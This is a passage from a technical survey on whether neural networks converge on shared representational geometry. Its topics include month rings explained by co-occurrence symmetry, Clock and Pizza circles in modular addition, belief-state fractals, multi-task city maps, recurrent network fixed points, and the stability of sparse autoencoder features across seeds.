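Training pushes the inner product of any two word vectors towards the matching entry of $M$, so $WW^\top\approx M$, where the rows of $W$ are the word vectors. An eigenvector of $M$ is a list of numbers, here one per word, that $M$ only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The best solution in a limited number of dimensions takes the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, as the coordinates of the embedding.

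This explains why different random seeds could give the same shape. The word counts fix all the inner products, which fix the cloud of points up to a rotation or reflection. But word2vec learns two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for the word as a neighbour. The counts then fix the word vectors only up to an invertible linear map, which can stretch the cloud. Karkada and colleagues recover the stronger result by assuming that the two sets of vectors start training as rotated copies of each other.

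Now number the months from 0 to 11, and suppose that each entry of their part of the matrix depends only on the interval $r$ between two months, with December next to January. Call this entry $C(r)$. Each row is then the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front. Mathematicians call such a matrix circulant, and its eigenvectors are always waves. To see why, take a wave that completes $n$ cycles a year, $v_j=e^{i\theta j}$ with $\theta=2\pi n/12$, and multiply it by the matrix:

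$$(Mv)_j=\sum_r C(r)\,e^{i\theta(j+r)}=\Big(\sum_r C(r)\,e^{i\theta r}\Big)\,v_j$$

Moving $r$ months along a wave only multiplies it by a constant, so the result is the same wave, rescaled. Because $C(r)=C(-r)$, the eigenvalue is the real number $\lambda_n=\sum_r C(r)\cos(2\pi nr/12)$, and the cosine and sine waves with $n$ cycles share it. The coordinates of month $j$ are therefore

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{12}}\left[\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos\tfrac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin\tfrac{2\pi j}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos\tfrac{4\pi j}{12},\ \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin\tfrac{4\pi j}{12},\ \dots\right]$$

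The first two coordinates have equal amplitudes, so they trace a circle. If $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue, this circle lies in the plane of the first two principal components, with the months in calendar order. Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee that order, because a different $C$ could give another wave the largest eigenvalue.

### The twelve months, worked through

In Wikipedia, the month entries fall off roughly exponentially with the interval. Karkada and colleagues give the year a length of 2 and add up every route from one month to another, forwards, backwards and with extra laps:

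$$C(\Delta x)=\sum_{m}e^{-|\Delta x+2m|/\sigma}$$

The parameter $\sigma$ sets how slowly the association fades. If we divide the year into very many points, the amplitude of the wave with $n$ cycles is

$$a_n=\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2}}$$

The variance along a wave is proportional to $a_n^2$. With $\sigma=1$, a decay length of six months, the first wave has $(1+4\pi^2)/(1+\pi^2)\approx 3.7$ times the variance of the second. This ratio is always between 1 and 4, so the first wave is always the largest, but the second is never negligible. For exactly twelve points, the ratio at $\sigma=1$ is 3.5, and the variance divides as follows:

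| Cycles per year | Share of variance | Months at the same point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 61% | None |
| 2 | 17% | Those six apart, such as January and July |
| 3 | 9% | Those four apart |
| 4 | 6% | Those three apart |
| 5 | 5% | None, but the calendar order is lost |
| 6 | 2% | Every other month |

The second wave rises and falls twice a year. Plotting it as a third dimension above the circle bends the ring into a saddle shape, like the edge of a Pringle. This explains the undulation that Modell and colleagues saw in Mistral 7B's rings.

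The symmetry determines which waves appear, but the text determines their sizes. If the association in a second body of text fades over one month instead of six ($\sigma=1/6$), the first wave has only 1.5 times the variance of the second wave. The two embeddings still have identical circles in their first two components, but their linear CKA over all coordinates is 0.92.

Years don't wrap round, so their matrix isn't circulant. With exponential decay, its eigenvectors are still sines and cosines (shifted to average 0), but they needn't complete a whole number of cycles. For $\sigma=1$, with the whole span of years given length 2, the first three complete about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles. The first eigenvector separates early years from late ones. The second separates both ends from the middle, which bends the line into a horseshoe, and later eigenvectors add ripples. A linear probe can still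 read the year from this curve, because a weighted sum of enough waves approximates a straight line.

### How well the predictions fit

Karkada and colleagues built embeddings for the 25,000 most common words of English Wikipedia and compared those for the months and the years 1700 to 2020 with the predicted curves. They did the same for activations from Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The plots match the predictions well in all cases. The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute size, because the simplest form of the proof assumes that $M$ has no negative eigenvalues, but the real matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

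The exceptions occur where the text breaks the symmetry. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, which have a disproportionate number of Wikipedia articles. "May" sits off the ring because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it stays off the ring at every layer when the prompt is just the month's name, but moves onto the ring over the layers when the prompt makes clear that it means the month.

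The years in GPT-2 small are harder for the theory to explain. If translation symmetry were exact, consecutive years would all be the same distance apart, but Modell and colleagues found that recent years are further apart. The theory could allow for this if text mentions recent years less uniformly, but its simplest version doesn't predict it.

In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured the fit for the months of the year. In a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia, the interval between two months explained 87% of the variation in their matrix entries. After a fitted rotation in each plane, the predicted and actual positions in the first four dimensions had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled.

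### The ring without any month pairs

The ring does not come only from how often months appear with each other. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but they actually edited the matrix, setting all 144 month-by-month entries to 0, the value for words that appear together only by chance. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, the months still formed a ring in the right order, and their inner products came close to the erased entries.

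The explanation is that many other words depend on the time of year. "Ski" appears near December more than near August, and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose that each seasonal word $i$ has a peak time $t_i$, and that its frequency at time $t$ is

$$P(i\mid t)=P(i)\,\big[1+g(t-t_i)\big]$$

where $g$ is a symmetric bump with an average of 0. If words occur independently once the time of year is given, averaging over the year yields

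$$P_{ij}=P_iP_j\big[1+K(t_i-t_j)\big]$$

where $K$ measures how much two such bumps overlap. The symmetry now follows from the model instead of being assumed, and it covers all the seasonal words. With $N$ of them, the largest eigenvalues grow in proportion to $N$, while the erased block stays at 144 entries. For large $N$, erasing it hardly changes the leading eigenvectors, and an embedding with limited dimensions keeps only those.

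As a check, Karkada and colleagues built embeddings from just the months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month pairs erased. The months again formed a ring, but they lost their order when the seasonal words were replaced with the number words "one" to "seventeen".

This helps explain why the same shape recurs across different training sets. Two companies' datasets can contain different sentences about months, as long as both contain plenty of text about weather, holidays and sport.

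### Symmetries other than a circle

Storan and colleagues extend the proof to other symmetries. A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the twelve shifts of the calendar. They prove that if a group's transformations leave the co-occurrence matrix unchanged, the embedding's coordinates are entries of the group's irreducible representations. These are the smallest blocks of matrices that can represent the group's transformations. For calendar shifts, the entries are the sines and cosines above. The theorem covers finite groups, many continuous ones, and spaces on which a group acts, such as the sphere.

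Their musical example shows how the data determine which of the permitted waves is largest. In 371 Bach chorales, how often two of the 24 major and minor chords appear together depends largely on a relation that stays the same when both chords are transposed or inverted. This symmetry accounts for 82% of the variation in the co-occurrence matrix. The largest wave goes round five times per octave, which places chords a semitone apart 150° from each other and chords a fifth (seven semitones) apart 30° from each other. This arrangement is the circle of fifths, a standard diagram in music theory. The predicted positions have a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the actual ones. ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, has the same structure, but that comparison is less independent because Storan and colleagues derived the prediction from the model's own activations instead of from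 chord counts.

Spherical harmonics are the counterparts of sines and cosines on a sphere. Earlier researchers had found that language models place stars and constellations on a sphere that matches the sky. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations from that work and found the harmonics in the predicted order in five of seven models. In Mistral Large 2, the objects' positions in the activations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with their true positions, after the researchers fitted a rotation and searched for the best three dimensions among the top four.

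They then looked for the same structure in text. Four old stargazing guides, chosen because their word counts correlated with position in the sky, gave a similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects. The Wikipedia sample showed no such correlation, though it was 130 times larger. In simulations, the word embeddings reached the language model's score with 32 to 64 times as much stargazing text. The sky sphere should therefore be missing from a model that has never seen such guides or similar text, and checking this would be a good test of the theory.

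### Why compression matters

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* explains the month ring differently. It trains a small autoencoder to compress a list of which of 10,000 words appear in a passage, then rebuild the list. There are fewer dimensions than words, so word directions have to overlap, and each word that is present changes the reconstruction of the others. This interference, which researchers usually treat as noise, can help when words tend to occur together. For example, "December" in a passage is evidence for "Christmas", so pointing their directions the same way improves the reconstruction. The same effect leads the autoencoder to arrange the months in a ring.

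This account differs from the co-occurrence theory of Karkada and colleagues in its predictions for wide networks. As the autoencoder gains dimensions, it can give each month its own perpendicular direction, and the ring disappears. In the co-occurrence theory, the ring survives extra dimensions because the vectors are trained to reproduce the co-occurrence matrix itself. Language models are trained on neither objective, so neither result settles whether much wider models will keep their rings. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours overlapping directions, and in the autoencoder it restored clusters of related words that had faded at larger widths.

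### The argument from task difficulty

None of this depends on what the model does with months. *Contravariance Theory* starts instead from the task, with the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions. It defines a task's difficulty at a given layer as $m$, the smallest number of nonlinear units a network of a given design needs to reach a given loss.

The first theorem assumes that a linear map (plus a shift) connects two networks' activations at two successive layers, before each layer's nonlinearity. It proves that at least $m$ of the $d$ units in the first of these layers match individual units in the other network, up to scale. The reason is easiest to see with ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with 0 and so have a kink there. An invertible linear map can't create or remove kinks, so the two networks must have them in the same places.

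By the second theorem, if two networks without redundant units agree linearly at the last layer, then their units match at every earlier layer, except for a set of weight settings with zero volume. Image classifiers trained from different seeds provide some supporting evidence. A linear map between them fits well before each nonlinearity and less well after it, as if each layer's weights restored the linear agreement between the networks.

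The assumptions are demanding:

- **Agreement at the end.** The theorem takes linear agreement at the last layer as given, and spreads it to the rest of the network.
- **No redundancy.** Real networks may have many spare or duplicate units. The paper suggests that $m/d$ is often moderate or high, but nobody has measured it.
- **Typical weights.** Training doesn't pick weights at random, so it could in principle favour the exceptional settings.

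A version of the guarantee for approximate agreement allows errors to grow by some factor at each layer. The paper doesn't compute these factors for real networks. A factor of 1.5 per layer would let an error grow about 190,000-fold over 30 layers, which would make the guarantee useless.

For transformers, the theory predicts individual matches inside the feedforward and attention parts, but only a linear match in the residual stream, where researchers have found most of the rings. It also doesn't guarantee high RSA or CKA scores, because duplicating a unit changes the distances between inputs without changing what the network can compute. The theory gives conditions under which two networks share a shape, but it doesn't predict that the shape will be a ring.

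### Where the explanations come apart

On the co-occurrence account, models trained on different texts should share a shape to the extent that those texts share the relevant statistics. The evidence from stargazing guides supports this for word embeddings, and Fu and colleagues' experiments with altered number data support it for transformers. Nobody has reported an equivalent experiment on the months of the year, such as training language models on text with the seasons removed. The theorems about task difficulty are of little help here, because they compare two networks on the same inputs and assume the networks already agree at the end.

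In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) consider categories without a cyclic symmetry, such as animal, bird and owl. They assume that words closer in the category tree co-occur more often, and confirm this in text. Under this assumption, they prove that the leading eigenvectors separate the broadest branches first, such as plants from animals, and then successively finer ones. The same pattern appears in word2vec embeddings and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B.

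A regular tree still has a symmetry, since its branches can be swapped. Many sets of words have none, and Storan and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't apply to them. Shapes can recur without symmetry, though, because the co-occurrence matrix determines the embedding however irregular it is. Two texts with similar co-occurrence statistics should therefore produce similar irregular shapes. Symmetry makes a shape simple enough to recognise, so researchers may be underestimating recurrence by looking mainly for rings and curves.

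**Deep layers.** The proofs cover word embeddings, which have no layers. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, tested how well average attention predicts activations in a transformer. They replaced each head's attention with the average attention from each kind of token to every other kind, then used the model's own weights to predict each token's average activation layer by layer. In GPT-2, the predictions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true averages through the middle layers, and above 0.75 even at the last layer. Replacing the measured attention with co-occurrence frequencies made the predictions worse, though they were still better than those from the other substitutes they tried.

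Co-occurrence therefore explains part of the geometry of deep layers, but each model's learned attention also shapes it. The balance shifts during training. In three sizes of Pythia, Adler and colleagues could replace all the attention with its averages early in training without raising the loss. This stopped working around the time the models learned to copy patterns from earlier in the prompt. Text statistics should best explain rings of average activations. What a model does with a particular sentence is harder to predict from those statistics and could differ more between models.

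**Shared text or shared computation.** Word embeddings have a month ring without doing any calendar arithmetic, so finding the ring in two language models is weak evidence that they compute with it in the same way. Consistent with this, Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B doesn't add months on its ring. Nava and Wyart similarly conclude that the geometry of category trees need not reflect any mechanism for handling hierarchies.

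*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* proposes telling the cases apart by checking whether the arrangement follows the correlations in the training data. The month ring does, but the circles in networks trained only on modular addition don't, because no two numbers appear together more often than any others. The paper attributes those circles to the computation, since the network needs sines and cosines of its inputs to work out the answer. Erasing everything except these values from one such network reduced accuracy only from 100% to 94%, while erasing the values themselves reduced it to 3%.

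## Do networks trained from scratch on one task build the same manifold?

Small networks trained on a single artificial task allow a cleaner test than language models do. Researchers know the task exactly, so they can work out in advance which shapes would solve it. They also control all the training data, and the networks need so little compute that researchers can train them with hundreds of random seeds. Networks that differ only in their seed usually form the same kind of shape. A different architecture, activation function or set of tasks can change the shape, even when every network solves its task.

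### Two ways to add on a circle

The best-studied task is modular addition, where the network receives $a$ and $b$ and outputs the remainder when $a+b$ is divided by $p$. Hours on a clock work this way with $p=12$. Many trained networks place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $\theta_a=2\pi fa/p$, where the frequency $f$ is how many times the numbers from 0 to $p-1$ go around the circle.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, argued that networks use this circle in two different ways. The "Clock" algorithm, which Kantamneni and Tegmark later reported in language models, adds the angles:

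$$(\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b+\cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b)=(\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b),\ \sin(\theta_a+\theta_b))$$

This requires multiplying the coordinates of $a$ by those of $b$, which attention can do. The "Pizza" algorithm only adds the two vectors:

$$(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)=2\cos\tfrac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}\left(\cos\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{\theta_a+\theta_b}{2}\right)$$

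On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2 o'clock, and the midpoint between 7 and 9 lies towards 8 o'clock. Both pairs sum to 4 modulo 12, and every pair with that sum has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. Doubling the angle sends both 2 and 8 o'clock to 4 o'clock, which is the correct sum. A network can approximately double the angle using absolute values, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|\approx\cos 2t$, and ReLU units compute absolute values easily.

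Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock. The pairs 5 and 11 and 1 and 7 both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 4 and 8. Pizza's output score for a candidate answer $c$ is the Clock's score, $\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b-\theta_c)$, multiplied by $|\cos\frac{\theta_a-\theta_b}{2}|$, which is zero for opposite numbers. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% for three circles.

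"The Clock and the Pizza" uses two measures to tell the algorithms apart, with $p=59$. Gradient symmetricity is close to 1 if small changes to the embeddings of $a$ and $b$ affect the output in the same way, as Pizza predicts. Distance irrelevance is high if the correct answer's score doesn't depend on $a-b$, as the Clock predicts. A transformer with constant attention scored 0.99 on gradient symmetricity and 0.17 on distance irrelevance, while one with ordinary learned attention scored 0.33 and 0.85. Networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as the learned attention was gradually strengthened. This counts against universality, the hypothesis that similar networks trained on similar data form the same features and circuits.

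Zhong and colleagues found circular embeddings in only 34% of their one-layer transformers and in 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves. However, the test for circles was strict and required all of the first four principal components to be almost pure waves. Principal component analysis can mix two circles of equal size, so the test may have missed some circles.

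### A disc and a torus

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, replied that the supposed Clock and Pizza networks form the same manifold. They describe the input to each first-layer hidden unit, before its ReLU, as

$$\cos(\theta_a+\phi^L)+\cos(\theta_b+\phi^R)$$

The phases $\phi^L$ and $\phi^R$ determine which values of $a$ and $b$ the unit responds to most strongly. If both phases equal $\phi$, the expression expands to

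$$(\cos\theta_a+\cos\theta_b)\cos\phi-(\sin\theta_a+\sin\theta_b)\sin\phi$$

All units with this frequency are then weighted sums of the same two numbers, which are the Pizza coordinates. As $a$ and $b$ vary, these coordinates fill a disc. If the phases differ, the units generally depend on four numbers:

$$(\cos\theta_a,\ \sin\theta_a,\ \cos\theta_b,\ \sin\theta_b)$$

These trace a torus because $a$ and $b$ each go around their own circle. Adding the first coordinate to the third and the second to the fourth projects the torus onto the disc. Both shapes differ from the Clock's circle of angle sums.

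Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared four architectures:

| Architecture | How it combines the two embeddings | First-layer shape | Variance in an example network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP-Add | Adds them | Disc | Over 99% in two components |
| Constant attention ("Pizza") | Mixes them with fixed weights | Disc | Over 99% in two components |
| Learned attention ("Clock") | Mixes them with learned weights | Disc | Over 99% in two components |
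| MLP-Concat | Places them side by side | Torus | About 25% in each of four components |

The two attention networks in the last column come from the original study by Zhong and colleagues, so the disc also appears in one of that study's networks that was supposed to be a Clock.

To check many seeds, they trained 703 one-hidden-layer networks (703 per architecture, according to the appendix) and recorded which pair $(a,b)$ activated each unit most. They then measured the distance between the architectures' distributions of these pairs, where 0 means identical. The two attention designs were about 0.03 apart, while MLP-Concat was 0.17 to 0.29 from the others.

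They also computed Betti numbers for networks with one, two and three layers, using 100 seeds for each model. In the first layer, MLP-Add and both attention designs mostly had the Betti numbers of a disc, (1, 0, 0), and MLP-Concat had those of a torus, (1, 2, 1). From the second layer on, MLP-Add and the attention designs had either a disc or a circle, while MLP-Concat went directly from a torus to a circle. Some of the discs in the outputs are really rings. In every case they checked by hand, persistent homology had missed a small hole.

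### Is a projection still the same manifold?

The reply largely succeeds against the original counterexample, since both attention designs form a disc in the first layer. But the agreement is less impressive for MLP-Add, which has to form a disc because each unit applies the same weights to both embeddings, so its two phases must be equal. MLP-Concat has separate weights for each input, so its phases can differ. Whether a network forms a disc or a torus therefore depends on how its architecture combines the inputs as well as on the task.

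The mathematical argument also assumes that each unit adds a function of $a$ to a function of $b$, which excludes the Clock's multiplication. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues support this assumption with measurements but also report that some units in the learned-attention networks have an extra term that depends on $a+b$, as a Clock would need. The two attention designs still differ clearly in gradient symmetricity, with a distance of 0.77 between their distributions, and less in distance irrelevance (0.21). The designs may therefore use their shared first-layer shape somewhat differently.

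To include the torus, the paper suggests that universality might mean networks learn either a universal manifold or linear projections of it. This is much weaker than claiming that they all learn the same manifold. A torus has holes that a disc lacks, and no invertible linear map connects the two, so they match neither topologically nor linearly. A common parent shape is informative here only because the torus needs just four dimensions, since any finite set of points is a linear projection of a large enough simplex.

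A linear probe can recover $a$ from the torus. On the disc, $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ fall on the same point, so no probe can recover their order.

However, the disc and the torus are two ends of a continuous range. If a unit's phases differ by $\delta$, the share of its variance outside the disc's two dimensions is $\sin^2(\delta/2)$. This share is only 3% when $\delta$ is 20°, and it averages one half when the phases are unrelated, as in MLP-Concat.

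Two networks can build the same kind of shape but arrange the numbers on it differently if their frequencies differ. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks used frequencies 3, 17 and 44. With $p=59$, there are 29 distinct frequencies, since $f$ and $59-f$ give mirror images of the same circle. If two networks each had three random frequencies and equally large circles, the CKA between their embeddings would average about 0.10. If they had no frequency in common, the CKA would be 0 and no linear map could align them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues avoid this problem by relabelling the inputs so that every frequency becomes 1. That is reasonable for comparing kinds of shape, but a probe transferred between the networks would fail without the same relabelling.

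Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, explain why circles appear. An earlier theory, neural collapse, predicts that a classifier with $K$ classes will arrange them as a regular simplex in $K-1$ dimensions, which separates them as widely as possible. For addition modulo 97 that would take 96 dimensions, but their trained network uses essentially two. They prove that the simplex improves the training loss by at most a fixed amount, while the circle reduces the weight penalty by an amount that grows in proportion to $K$. The circle therefore gives the lower total loss once weight decay exceeds a threshold of order $1/K$. On this account, recurrence depends on the training recipe as well as the task. Their proof that the points are evenly spaced assumes a two-dimensional classifier, so it doesn't explain networks that use several circles at once.

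### Fractals made of beliefs

Another set of experiments uses sequences from a hidden Markov model, a system that moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a token at each step. An ideal predictor sees only the tokens, so it keeps a probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities, $\eta$, is its belief state. After token $x$, Bayes' rule updates it to

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1}$$

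The matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from each state to each other state. Since $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

For example, suppose a process repeats the pattern "0, 1, random bit", and the predictor starts at an unknown point in it. If the first token it sees is a 1, there is a 2/3 chance that the random bit comes next and a 1/3 chance that the pattern is about to restart. If the second token is also a 1, it must be the random bit, because a restart would have produced a 0. The next token must then be 0.

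A process called Mess3 has three hidden states, so each belief about its state is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs reached after different sequences form a fractal. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer to predict Mess3's tokens and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct beliefs. The predicted fractal appeared in a plane of the final layer. A map fitted on 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre, so the regression alone did not produce the fractal.

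In a second process, many beliefs imply the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later tokens. The transformer still represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between beliefs well ($R^2=0.95$) and distances between next-token predictions poorly ($R^2=0.31$). The geometry appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined all the layers, and not in any single layer. Comparing one layer from each of two models could therefore miss a shape that both models contain.

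The same geometry recurs in other architectures. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained transformers and three types of recurrent network (LSTMs, GRUs and plain RNNs) on Mess3 and two other processes. An ordinary hidden Markov model would need infinitely many states to produce one of the other two, but the mathematics of a single quantum bit can describe it, and the beliefs then lie in a flat disc. Only this compact description is quantum, since the networks are ordinary programs.

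Trained networks of every architecture formed the predicted shapes, but untrained networks did not. Riechers and colleagues fitted a linear map (plus a shift) from all layers to the theoretical beliefs. After this fit, the similarities between pairs of contexts in transformers and LSTMs matched the theory with an $R^2$ of 0.99 to 1.00. This is strong evidence that the shapes match linearly across architectures, but the map could have removed differences in how the shapes were stretched.

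The task doesn't require this linear arrangement. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves their second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Gradient descent evidently tends towards one of several possible solutions.

Architecture matters more in the intermediate steps. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, looked inside a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 and found a different fractal between the attention and feedforward parts. Exact belief updating is sequential, since each update starts from the previous belief. Attention handles all earlier tokens in parallel and adds up their contributions, so the best it can do at position $d$ is roughly

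$$\pi+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big(\Pr(S_d\mid z_s)-\pi\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any tokens, and each term is the correction from token $z_s$ alone. The corrections fade with distance, by a factor of 0.55 per step in their example. This formula predicts the intermediate fractal, which the feedforward part then reshapes into the correct one. A recurrent network can update its belief one token at a time, so it doesn't need to form the intermediate fractal.

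Belief geometry also appears in a large pretrained model that was not trained on these processes. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) prompted Qwen3.5-9B with long sequences from hidden Markov models, and linear probes recovered the beliefs from its activations. A probe trained on one version of a process worked well on similar versions but poorly on dissimilar ones.

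### More tasks, more agreement

Networks trained on different tasks can also represent the same underlying world. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) used the map coordinates of 5,075 cities to generate seven kinds of geometry question, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. Small transformers received only arbitrary city numbers and the answers, not the coordinates.

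Models trained on a single task arranged the cities very differently. Training on distances produced thread-like structures, training on angles produced a two-dimensional surface, and training on compass directions produced separate clusters. A linear probe could recover the coordinates from most of these models, so models can have different geometries even when the same map can be decoded from them.

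| Models compared (layer 5) | CKA |
| --- | --- |
| One task each, different tasks | As low as 0.48 |
| Two tasks each, different pairs of tasks | Above 0.84 |
| Two tasks each, same pair, different seeds | At least 0.89 |

Training on more tasks also raised agreement between models with no tasks in common, which levelled off at about 0.85 for two and three tasks in layers 4 to 6. Single-task models varied substantially even between seeds, and adding tasks reduced this variation. With more than 4,000 cities and 256 numbers per city, unrelated random data would score only about 0.05, so having too few points doesn't explain the high values.

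Park interprets this as partial support for the idea that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one. But the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the number of tasks. Each task had a million distinct examples, and every model trained on 42 million in total, including repeats, so two-task models saw twice as many distinct examples, each half as often. All the models had the same architecture, and all the tasks depended on the same coordinates. Tasks that depend on unrelated facts might not make representations more similar.

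A model with a shared map may still fail to fit new information into it. Park added 100 invented cities to a model trained on all seven tasks. When the fine-tuning data included distance questions, the model often placed the new cities off the existing map, and a probe's errors in locating them were almost ten times as large as when the data had no distance questions.

### Shared dynamics, different geometry

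Some of the strongest evidence against a shared shape comes from recurrent networks. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. The networks covered every combination of four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, with 30 seeds for each.

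In one task, the network has to remember the latest value, +1 or −1, on each of three input channels. A typical network stores the eight possible memories as stable fixed points at the corners of a cube. A fixed point is a state the network stays in when no new input arrives. Unstable fixed points between the corners direct the network from one memory to another.

The researchers compared geometry with a version of canonical correlation analysis that first discards low-variance directions. The networks clustered by architecture and activation function. This measure ignores stretching and shearing among the directions it keeps, so stretched cubes alone can't explain the differences. CKA gave similar clusters. The researchers then reduced each network to a graph of its fixed points and the routes between them, and these graphs were very similar across architectures.

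The agreement in dynamics has limits. Maheswaranathan and colleagues could compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, so they discarded the fewer than 10% that had an unusual number. In a task of adding up a noisy signal, the arrangements of fixed points still clustered by activation function. Plain recurrent networks stored the running total along one main direction, while the more complex architectures spread it over several.

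They also found that a trained network can look more like an untrained one than like another trained network with a different activation function. A similarity score between two networks may therefore reflect their design more than what they learned.

When only the seed and the scale of the starting weights vary, the geometry agrees much better. Qian and Pehlevan trained 40 recurrent networks of the same design to add up one of two noisy signals, and a linear map could predict each network's activity almost perfectly from that of the others. They then trained more networks, penalizing activity from which a linear map could predict the earlier networks' activity. They exempted the part of the activity that directly produces the output, because any network that solves the task must share it.

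The penalised networks still solved the task, but used oscillations instead of lines of fixed points. On the three-channel memory task, they stored memories in constantly changing activity without stable fixed points. Some of these alternative solutions outperformed the standard one under difficult or unfamiliar conditions. Agreement across ordinary seeds therefore shows which solution a training method favours, but it can't establish that the task has only one.

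## Do sparse autoencoders recover the same features in different runs?

When a small network is trained on one known task, researchers can work out in advance which shapes to look for. They can't do this for most of what a language model represents, so they often search its activations with a sparse autoencoder. But an autoencoder is also a network that starts from random weights, so two of them may describe the same thing in different ways. If the autoencoders of two models contain different features, the difference may come from the models or from the autoencoders. Researchers therefore need to check whether two autoencoders trained on one model agree before asking whether two models hold the same features.

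### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z=\sigma(W_{enc}h+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat h=W_{dec}z+b_{dec}$$

Each entry of $z$ is called a latent. Its row in $W_{enc}$ determines which activations switch it on, and its column in $W_{dec}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. For GPT-2 small, $h$ has 768 entries and $z$ might have 16,384. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. In the common TopK design, it also sets all but the $k$ largest values to zero. An older design instead uses an L1 penalty, a term in the training loss proportional to the sum of the latents' values.

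Training minimises the squared error $\|h-\hat h\|^2$, so any two sets of directions that reconstruct the activations equally well with equally few latents are equally good solutions.

### One model, different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on a feedforward layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. Latents have no fixed order, so they matched them across the two autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

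By this standard, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their 32,768 latents. For autoencoders with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest partner in another run fired on fragments of words.

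Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured stability latent by latent. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. A latent's reappearance probability is the share of the other $N=95$ autoencoders that contain a similar decoder direction:

$$\hat p_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\left\{\max_j\cos(e_i,e_j^{(k)})\ge 0.7\right\}$$

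The average was about 0.75. Just over half of the latents (52.2%) reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and 9.8% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures look much better than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but this test ignores the encoder and uses a dictionary an eighth of the size, and they found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow.

A cosine of 0.7 is far too high to be chance. The best match for a random direction among 16,384 others in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.14. But the match is still loose. The two directions are 46° apart, and even the best rescaling of one leaves about half of the other's squared length unexplained ($1-0.7^2=0.51$).

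The unstable latents also matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable latents, and sets of unstable latents four times as large to make up for their lower activity. Removing the unstable ones changed both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions much less. Automatically generated descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 38.9% of the time, compared with 11.3% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent responds to something like a word fragment or a punctuation mark.

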